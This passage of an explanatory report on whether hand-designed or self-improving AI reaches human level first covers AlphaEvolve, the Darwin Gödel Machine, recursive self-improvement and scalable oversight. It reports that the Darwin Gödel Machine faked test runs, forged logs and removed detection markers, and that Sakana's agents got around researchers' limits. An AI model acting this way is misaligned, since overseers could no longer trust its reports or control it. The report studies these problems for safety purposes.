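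Clune adds the condition that the benefits of getting general AI sooner must outweigh the risks of getting it through AI-GAs. He believes they do, though he regards AI-GAs as the more dangerous route to it. A researcher might start a run without realising that it had the right ingredients, and people would have less control over the values of whatever emerged.

### Objectives that mislead

Clune's preference for open-ended search comes from an argument by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Suppose someone tries to evolve human-level intelligence from bacteria by giving each generation an IQ test and breeding from the top scorers. Every bacterium scores zero, so the test gives no basis for choosing which ones to breed. It can't guide selection until some organism is as intelligent as a human child.

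A score can also mislead a search. If a robot in a maze earns more reward the closer it gets to the exit, it may drive up to the wall nearest the exit and stay there, because the way out begins by turning back. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck in the same way when every small change makes its current solution worse, even if far better solutions exist. Researchers call an objective deceptive when it leads a search into such dead ends.

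Stanley and Lehman think that very ambitious objectives are usually deceptive. Clune illustrates this with the microwave oven. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have produced it, because the technology came from radar.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was novelty search, which ignores the objective and rewards behaviour that has not appeared earlier in the search. It solved problems whose dead ends trapped searches aimed directly at the goal. But rewarding novelty alone does little to encourage good performance, so Clune and others developed quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best solution of each kind, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, fat one. If an altered copy of one robot outperforms the best robot of another kind, it replaces that robot, much as technology developed for radar came to be used in microwave ovens. Clune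 reports that this switching between goals considerably improves the results.

The argument is convincing about bacteria and IQ tests, but text prediction has proved a much better objective than an IQ test. Even a network with random weights can start improving at once, and on Gwern's account further progress is rewarded all the way up to reasoning. Clune could answer that the text records an open-ended process, human culture, and that the models learn from discoveries that took people thousands of years. That seems right, but a project that trains on those discoveries doesn't have to repeat the search that produced them.

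Clune also accepts that aiming at a chosen task can work when the learner doesn't have far to go. In 2019 every learner was very far from general intelligence. A model that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis is in a different position, because a slightly better model would score slightly higher on many hard tests. The argument about deception still mostly holds where no such test exists. For instance, if Sutskever is right that machine learning lacks some principle, nobody can score a half-finished idea by how close it is to that principle.

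### Open-endedness after language models

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the case for open-ended search around language models. All eight worked at Google DeepMind. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable, and they define both terms by how well the observer can predict what the system will produce next.

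Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting what the system will produce at time *T*, after seeing everything it produced up to time *t*. Let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later time *T*′ such that

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

So however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is always on its way. The system is learnable if, whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

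E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

This means that seeing more of the past always helps.

A television showing random static is not open-ended. The observer soon learns how the dots are distributed, and after that no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because it remains surprising but watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the new ones. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended to an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of flight.

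By this definition AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was open-ended during training. It kept finding strategies that surprised professionals, and players could improve by studying them, although it could only play Go. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, was broader but stopped producing anything new after about a month.

A language model trained on a fixed body of text doesn't meet the definition, because an observer who could model all of that text would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. Hughes and colleagues allow that this reasoning doesn't hold if the makers keep retraining the model on new data, or if the model combines ideas in its prompt and something outside it checks the results. Both are now ordinary practice, so the conclusion about the models of 2024 doesn't carry over to those of 2026. The refutation of the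 Exponential Time Hypothesis was novel to every human observer and evidently learnable, since other researchers soon simplified it. But the definition requires a system to keep producing such results, and one result can't establish that it will.

The paper's main argument is that a superhuman intelligence must be able to make discoveries that no person could, and must therefore be open-ended. Even if that is true, it describes the finished system rather than how to build it. A hand-designed model might become capable of endless discovery, just as people do without an outer loop redesigning their brains. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a model can't efficiently learn to make discoveries from a fixed dataset, because discovery depends on trying things and adapting to the results, and people seldom write down the whole process by which an idea developed. This is a good argument for letting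 models learn from experiments, but reinforcement learning already does that with architectures and learning algorithms that people chose.

Their claim also concerns superhuman intelligence, whereas this report is about human-level AI. They call language models significant progress towards human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, so one could accept the whole paper and still expect the manual route to reach human level first. They did predict that improvement from scaling on passively collected data alone "will soon plateau". Laboratories have since added so much reinforcement learning that outsiders cannot tell whether that improvement has plateaued.

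The paper is most useful on Clune's unsolved problem of what to reward the environment generator for. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has learned something about what people find interesting. It can therefore suggest sensible variations on a task, where random mutation would mostly produce useless ones, and judge which are worth keeping. This makes open-ended search far more practical than it was in 2019. It also makes a largely hand-designed product central to the generative route.

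### Recursive and the 2026 version

Tim Rocktäschel, one of the eight, later co-founded Recursive with Clune, Richard Socher and five others. When the company launched publicly in May 2026, it was four months old, had fewer than 30 employees and was valued by investors at $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Clune was right that a small team could start work on this route. But the company needs a great deal of computation, and in July it signed a $410 million agreement with Amazon's cloud business (Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS*).

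Recursive's founders keep Clune's two main reasons in their founding statement. The first is evolution. They add cultural evolution to Darwin's and describe both as processes that build up an archive of discoveries and never stop. The second is a trend in machine learning for "AI-driven processes" to replace hand-designed methods as computation and data grow. Clune wrote of learned solutions in 2019, but "AI-driven" covers more, since it includes a language model that reads the literature and proposes a new optimiser much as a human researcher would. The founders conclude that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms.

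According to The Decoder, Rocktäschel also takes up the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea that knowledge may grow so fast that people can no longer absorb it, and he wants to get past that barrier by automating the scientific method. Clune made a more modest version of this point in 2019, when he observed that nobody could read all the important papers on every building block.

The approach no longer starts from almost nothing. In 2019 Clune imagined environments that would turn an "initially unintelligent agent", the equivalent of a newborn, into a general intelligence. Recursive plans to begin with AI that improves AI, which requires a model that can already program and run experiments. Clune's undated essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, written after Recursive was founded, treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. They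 used to be quite different, because the AI-GA of 2019 was a simple process that would end with an intelligent system, while an AI has to be fairly intelligent before it can start improving itself.

Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes the company's first model, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop, which people and AI agents built together in under four months. An automated system called the Eureka Machine proposed ideas, tested them and used the results to decide what to try next. To find the architecture, it started from a baseline with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them used for any one token, and tried different widths and arrangements of the specialist sub-networks. It settled on 40 billion weights, with 2.5 billion used per token. The system made a real design choice, but within a general layout that people had invented.

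So far Recursive has also kept people in charge of the goals. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automates the research loop "for a target objective", which resembles the target-task approach more than the open-ended approach Clune preferred. Socher was more direct in December 2026, telling a conference audience that "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the company's AI improves itself. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* that Socher meant this as reassurance about control. Keeping that control may well be prudent, but Clune considered generating rewards and environments the hardest pillar and the most likely to yield historic discoveries. In May, Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) had described the company's bet as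 self-improvement "without human intervention".

Socher also gave an example of how a hand-written reward goes wrong. The quickest way for an AI to raise a customer satisfaction score is to have a million bots phone the service line and give top ratings. An AI that had to get its ratings from real customers offered each caller a $1,000 gift certificate.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, thinks such systems still depend on people. According to Yang, quoted in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and the AI is not good enough at judging its own results, so an open-ended loop might stall after one turn. Clune told Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refining. He gave self-improving AI a chance of about 10% within two years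 and 50% within five. These odds are more specific than anything he offered in 2019, but they don't show which route will reach human-level AI first, because a hand-designed system could get there before self-improving AI arrives.

Clune's route is much cheaper when it starts from a capable model instead of evolving intelligence from simple learners, which is why investors will now fund it. But Recursive then can't begin its loop until the manual route has produced a model good enough to do the research.

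## The case that hand-designed models will take over the design work

A third group expects the two routes to merge. People design a language model by hand, the model learns to do AI research, and it then designs its successors. OpenAI and Anthropic already build models that can do some of this research, so they could reach the last step by continuing on the manual route.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its AI systems. Anthropic thinks that, with enough computation, this trend points to a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. It calls this recursive self-improvement, and adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome isn't inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is aiming for an "automated AI researcher". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit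 a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

This plan avoids the hardest part of each route. People don't have to find every remaining building block themselves, and the search doesn't have to start with learners that know nothing. But the plan works only if a hand-designed model trained on text and tests can improve the way people make models, and can keep doing so after it has found the easy improvements.

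### Propose, test and keep

Most of this work uses the same loop. Someone supplies a working program and a way to score it. In each round, the loop picks a program from an archive of earlier versions and gives it to a language model, usually with its score and a few other good versions. The model writes a change, and the computer runs and scores the changed program. The new version goes into the archive, and the next round may start from it or from an older one. This is an outer loop like the one in architecture search, except that a language model proposes the designs.

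Older evolutionary programs edit code at random. Such edits usually break the program, so the search wastes much of its computation on versions that don't run. Programmers can limit the edits to sensible ones, such as swapping one complete expression for another, but they have to write the rules for those edits in advance. A language model doesn't need such rules. According to *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, a blog post by an academic who works on evolutionary algorithms, the versions a language model writes tend to be complete, readable programs. The model can also draw on roughly what people know about the problem, so it can try a textbook technique that a random search would find only by chance.

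The same knowledge biases the model towards solutions people have already tried. The post's author thinks the archive partly corrects for this by repeatedly giving the model the best versions so far to improve on. It is an open question how far beyond human knowledge this can go, and the author suspects that going much further will still require some random mutation.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a division of labour in which people specify the goal and the system finds a way to reach it. The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that scores the result. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally produces better ones. AlphaEvolve keeps good programs of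 different kinds in an archive, using ideas from quality-diversity algorithms.

One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers using as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better one of the same general type, except for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

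AlphaEvolve got there by improving a standard program that uses gradient descent to look for multiplication methods. The researchers gave it the program, and it made the improvements in 15 steps. It changed the optimiser, added noise that fades as the search proceeds, and wrote a penalty that pulls the numbers towards whole numbers and halves. The penalty takes about twenty lines of code, and a random edit that produced only half of those lines would probably crash the program. The idea for the penalty wasn't entirely the model's, though, because the researchers had asked for nearly whole-number solutions in the prompt.

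Novikov and colleagues then removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. In one test they discarded the archive and gave the model the same starting program every time. In others they left the background information out of the prompt, let the system change only one function, or used a single small model. Each change clearly reduced performance on the matrix problem. Removing the archive or the background information also hurt performance on a second problem, finding how many spheres can touch a central one.

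The archive and the model both contribute, and the model seems to contribute more than it used to. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of proposals, changed at most 10 to 20 lines of code and gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals and improves with a better model. The loop also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

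AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, which involves multiplying huge matrices that the chips have to split into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size of the blocks. Its makers collected the matrix shapes that Google's engineers use, ran the search on half and kept the other half as a test. The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

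Gemini supplies AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the system had made its own successor faster to train. But this loop is slow. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and estimate that a round takes months. If each round cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds.

Some later gains are larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and that Google now uses it regularly in designing its AI chips. The announcement also mentions progress on neural network building blocks, which would change a model's design as well as its speed.

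People have had to keep guiding the system after writing a scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months steering it. They kept discovering constraints they had not thought to state, and adjusted the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. Google now sells AlphaEvolve to other companies, and customers design the scoring themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

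### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that changes its code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about a practical system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The paper's senior authors were Robert Lange, of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and Clune.

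The system is a coding agent, meaning a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. The first agent had a command line and an editing tool that could only replace whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, and a separate model reads that agent's test records and suggests a feature to add. The agent adds the feature to its own code, and the new agent takes a programming test. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

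The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*α* − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of test tasks the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, its weight falls to about that of the weaker agent with none. The search therefore concentrates on good agents but can still select the others.

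Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two tests, SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot test. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single passage. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

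The best agent the search produced scored about the same on SWE-bench as the best open-source agent that was designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organisers, but lower than the best closed-source agents. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both, so this is a small practical example of Stanley and Lehman's argument about misleading objectives.

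The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues changed how the system worked. The Polyglot figures come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
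| System always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote every change, the score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on agents getting better at rewriting agents. Letting the improved agents do the rewriting added another 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%, which is more direct evidence that the agents had become better at rewriting agents. On Polyglot the difference was only five tasks out of 50, but it probably wasn't luck, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

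People fixed much of the system in advance, including the tests, the archive and the formula for picking agents. The language models also stayed the same. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, OpenAI's o1 suggested them, and OpenAI's o3-mini took the Polyglot test. In principle an agent could rewrite the script that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because training takes so much computation.

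The Polyglot results show how much the choice of model can matter. With o3-mini, the evolved agent scored 30.7%. The starting agent, which had none of the evolved features, scored 32.0% when the researchers ran it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eighty rounds of self-modification therefore raised the score slightly less than switching from one hand-designed model to another did. Adding the evolved features to the Claude agent raised its score by only 1.3 points.

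The SWE-bench results suggest the opposite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting agent and 59.5% with the evolved one. Poor tools can evidently keep a good model from using most of its ability. The loop is good at improving those tools, but it can't give the model abilities that no arrangement of tools would bring out.

The scoring has weaknesses too. Kahn (2025) reports in *Past the event horizon?* that the system sometimes claimed to have run tests it hadn't, and forged the logs. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it often cheated less, but in some cases it removed the markers they used to catch it. They noticed because they had a complete record of the code changes, which the system could not alter. This is a good reason to keep the scoring out of the system's reach, even though that also keeps people in charge of what counts as an improvement.

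### Sakana's programme

Sakana AI now wants to extend the loop to the models themselves. Its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab plans to build models designed for agents from the start and to use them in an "AI Scientist" that carries out research from the first idea to the finished paper. In the next phase, agents would write, test and check the code of the models they run on. The company then hopes to make the method available to countries and institutions that can't afford the largest computing clusters.

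Some of Sakana's earlier work has already changed how models train. In 2024 a language model working in an evolutionary loop wrote DiscoPOP, a method for training other models on people's preferences between answers. In 2025 a system called ShinkaEvolve found a new formula for spreading work across the specialist sub-networks in models like DeepSeek's. Both change the learning algorithm, one of Clune's three pillars. They are closer to his idea than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine, though each replaced only one part of a procedure that people had designed.

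Sakana wants its loop to be the most "sample-efficient", meaning that it needs few trials, and cites ShinkaEvolve's success on hard optimisation problems with only 150 trials. That saves computation in the search, but not in training the model that makes the proposals. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained, and one run on SWE-bench still took about two weeks. A small laboratory can take part in this research if it has access to somebody else's strong model. But to rewrite a model's own architecture, it would have to train models to find out whether its changes worked.

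The company has reported self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents that find ways around the limits its researchers set. It treats these failures as the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

### When a loop is recursive

A loop can improve an agent's code or a model's training for many rounds without being recursive. A useful test, from *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. AlphaEvolve's better multiplication method fails this test. AlphaEvolve's speedup of Gemini's training passes only weakly, since it makes the next model arrive a little sooner.

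Let *s*(*A*) be the score of an agent *A* on its ordinary tasks, and let *g*(*A*) be the average gain when *A* tries to improve a standard program with a fixed amount of computation. If *A*′ is the next version of *A*, ordinary improvement means *s*(*A*′) > *s*(*A*). Recursive improvement also requires *g*(*A*′) > *g*(*A*). For progress to speed up, *g* has to grow faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find.

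Few experiments measure *g* separately. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends a comparison in which the original improver keeps making the changes while the rest of the system gets better. Zhang and colleagues did essentially this when they had the starting agent write every change, and the extra 11 points on SWE-bench suggest that *g* rose. They had assumed it would, because rewriting a coding agent is a coding task. The assumption wouldn't hold for an agent that translates poetry. *Hyperagents* (2026) tries to remove the need for it by also letting the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself.

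In September 2026, Wen and colleagues surveyed this field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The main obstacles Wen and colleagues identify are unreliable feedback, interacting changes, and a lack of independent checks.

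The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence that a system can get better at making improvements, but the evidence covers only 80 rounds and tasks with automatic tests. Newer work has not obviously gone further. *Recursa* (November 2026) proposes a system that would improve its model, the software around the model and its store of knowledge, but so far the system has improved only its store of knowledge.

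AI companies often use the term more loosely. Some count any contribution an AI makes to improving a model, as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains, while others mean a fully autonomous process. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next for years. On the loose definition, recursive self-improvement has therefore been happening for years. Anthropic's September 2026 figure, that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, describes much more than help with code. But it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not whether *g* is rising.

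### Which route should get the credit

One can argue that all of this belongs to the manual route, because the loops are tools that engineers use, like compilers. People designed the first model, and the loops depend on what it learned from human writing. AlphaEvolve did worse with a small model, and switching to a different model improved the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot score as much as its own search did. Many of the loops' proposals are also human ideas. In one example, where AlphaEvolve is working on an image classifier, the model suggests replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW because AdamW is generally better. People invented AdamW and had already found that it was generally better.

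The opposing argument is that every AI-GA has to start from something people made. Clune allowed neural networks among the starting parts, and his definition doesn't exclude a large one trained on internet text. The loop also comes partly from research on open-ended search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces it through work in which Lehman, the co-inventor of novelty search, used language models to mutate programs. Zhang and colleagues place their Darwin Gödel Machine in the tradition of AI-GAs.

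This second argument is more convincing about what could happen than about what has happened. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its model's architecture, learning algorithm or training environment, which an AI-GA is supposed to find. AlphaEvolve mostly made an existing design more efficient to train. If either had produced a human-level system in this way, people would still have designed nearly all of the learner, so the manual route should count as having got there first. The automatic route should count as first if a loop found the architecture and training tasks of the first human-level system, even if a hand-designed model made the proposals.

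A company might still direct such a search closely. OpenAI has conceded that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (Fortune, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, and "aligned" means that the system still acts on its makers' intentions. A laboratory that doesn't yet know how to do this safely has reason to keep people choosing the goals and checking the results after it has automated the design. The generative route could then win by one of the three rules for naming a winner and lose by another.

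The third view is therefore mainly a prediction that hand design comes first and automated design later. It leaves open whether AI reaches human level before or after the change. A model that could do every part of AI research as well as the best researchers would already be close to human level, and people would have designed it. In that case hand design would reach human level first, just before automated design replaced it. But the loops described here need only a model that can write good code and a score that a computer can calculate. Models could therefore redesign their successors while they were still worse than people at work that is hard to score, and those successors might be the first to match people at it.

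## Can people keep designing systems they do not understand?

Rocktäschel takes up Lem's point that knowledge may outgrow people's ability to absorb it, which is one form of an old worry about engineering. If people can only build what they understand, and human-level AI is too complicated for them to understand, hand design will fall short of it. An automated search might still reach it, since evolution produced the brain without understanding anything.

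The worry is that designers may face too many interacting parts to combine, have too little insight into why a trained system works, or be unable to judge work that is better than their own.

### Too many parts to combine

Clune expected building blocks to be hard to fit together for other reasons besides clashes between them. They can be combined in a great many ways, and debugging would be hard because each part of the machine would probably be a learned black box, so nobody could easily tell which part to adjust when the whole machine failed. He noted that even in projects that had joined six to thirteen blocks, researchers couldn't measure what each one contributed.

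A design with 30 blocks has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of blocks that might interact. If each block comes in three variants, there are 3³⁰ complete designs, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, and testing them all at one per second would take more than six million years.

Engineers start from a design that works, change one block, and keep the change if the score goes up. With 30 blocks and two alternatives for each, trying each change on its own takes 60 tests. Trying every pair of changes to different blocks takes another 1,740, which a large laboratory could run on small networks. Engineers don't have to test every possible design, because they need only one that is good enough.

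One can also reply that successful systems use few blocks. McGrew's list of necessary ideas has only three entries, but this is partly because of how he counts. The transformer is part of a single entry on his list, yet it normally uses at least eight items on Clune's list: attention, skip connections, normalisation, activation functions, carefully chosen starting weights, an elaborate optimiser, a learning-rate schedule and regularisation. People combined these and now treat the result as one part. They would probably reach 30 blocks the same way, by adding to a combination that already works.

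Testing one change at a time fails when the interactions are strong. Let *a* and *b* be the gains from making two changes separately, and let *i* be the extra effect of making both. The joint gain is

*a* + *b* + *i*

If *i* is small, testing each change separately gives the right answer. But if *a* and *b* are both −1 and *i* is 5, the pair would raise the score by 3, and an engineer who tests one change at a time would reject both. Testing pairs solves this, and AI agents have found some changes that help only together, but finding changes that work only in threes would take 32,480 tests. A search that keeps some of its worse designs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, can also get past a temporary drop in score. This is an advantage, though engineers could keep some of their worse designs too.

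Now suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *i* is −4. Each change raises the score by itself, but together they lower it by 2. Something like this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them. Several changes in this update had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

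An engineer can normally catch this kind of interaction by testing the combined system. OpenAI did test it, but missed the interaction that made the model sycophantic because none of the tests before release was designed to detect sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then began to withdraw it three days later.

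The number of combinations is therefore a weaker argument against hand design than it looks. Engineers fail to handle interactions when an improvement requires several changes at once, when an effect appears only in a system too expensive to train repeatedly, or when an interaction causes damage that nobody thought to test for. An automated search can help find improvements that require several changes at once if it has enough computation, but it has the same trouble as engineers with the other two cases.

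### Improving networks that nobody can explain

Nobody can read a large network's weights and explain in full why it behaves as it does, but this has not stopped people from improving networks by the manual route. Clune called networks "inscrutable black boxes" in 2019, when they were tiny compared with those he thought general AI would need. People have since made them enormously larger and more capable by experiment. Hoffmann's team, for example, improved the balance between network size and the amount of training text without knowing what any of its models had learned.

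An experiment can show that a change helped under the conditions of the test, but designers who don't know why it helped can't be sure it will help elsewhere. They have to test it again at larger sizes and on other data, which makes progress slower and more expensive but hasn't stopped it.

Until recently, designers at least understood their own work, such as the code they wrote and the reasons for each experiment, but that is now changing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects remarks from people at the leading laboratories. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam thinks human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive, and he barely looks at raw code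 now. Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

These are only anecdotes, but Bodkin and colleagues also measured how closely people review code in open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024 with the second quarter of 2026, when the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. About 80% of the changes with no detectable AI involvement still got a formal review from another person. But human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their earlier level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with traces of AI use. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, but the fall is large enough to suggest that people are reading less closely.

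Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test whether laboratory staff understand their own research. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to pause development of that piece, and any release that depended on it, until they could. The staff would need to understand the architecture, the code and the research process thoroughly, but they would not have to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour, which the field has never understood. No laboratory has tried these audits yet.

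A laboratory that loses track of its code can still make better models, but its work becomes harder to classify. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result. People who approve designs they can't explain are still directing the research in some sense, but they are no longer doing what Clune meant by manual AI.

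### Judging work better than one's own

A designer who can't explain a system can still compare it with another. People have a more serious problem if they can't tell which of two pieces of work is better, because then they can't choose between designs or notice a model's mistakes.

The best data on how AI affects human checking come from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The study attributes a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from a company-wide increase, and the study could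 not determine how much of that was due to AI.

| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

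The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that later had to be undone did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and suggests that much of the old checking may have been unnecessary. But as He and colleagues acknowledge, this measure would miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The company had also given its engineers unlimited AI tools, and many of its repositories were new, so its results were probably better than most firms would get.

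The reviewers in the study ran out of time, but with another hour, most of them could presumably have judged most of the changes. Bodkin and colleagues expect this shortage of attention to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't follow. More reviewers, or closer checks on a sample of the work, would help with the shortage but not with work that no reviewer can understand.

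Researchers call that harder problem scalable oversight. One proposed method is debate, where two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the single model had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate. When a person took the single model's place, many of the judges' mistakes happened because that person had hidden the relevant evidence. This is worrying for AI research because a person who reads one model's report on its own experiments is in the same position as those judges.

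Other methods divide up the work of judging. In recursive reward modelling, models help people evaluate other models, in a hierarchy that ultimately rests on human judgement. A process reward model scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for scoring steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a single step can often be checked, and calls it premature to rank the methods for agents doing open-ended work. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

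*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how oversight weakens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. It measures ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which someone rated 400 points below an opponent expects to win about one game in eleven. When the overseer is 400 points weaker in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in a game about finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. These estimates come from simple games, but finding a backdoor hidden by a better programmer, at which the overseer usually fails, is much closer to supervising AI research than judging a debate is.

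Some work is easy to check even if it was hard to produce. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes an account of an automated system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computing. The system had a complete proof by the third day, which was verified with Lean, a program that checks proofs. People could be sure the conjecture was true before they understood the argument. Clark takes this as a sign that science is starting to move faster than people can understand it.

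*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) suggests extending the idea to software. People would judge only the decisions and specifications that changes must satisfy, which are shorter and far fewer than the changes themselves, and machines would check each change against them. The paper labels this as opinion. It could save people a lot of attention, but a specification protects them only if a test enforces it. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the sycophantic update still passed the company's checks.

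### Who chooses the score

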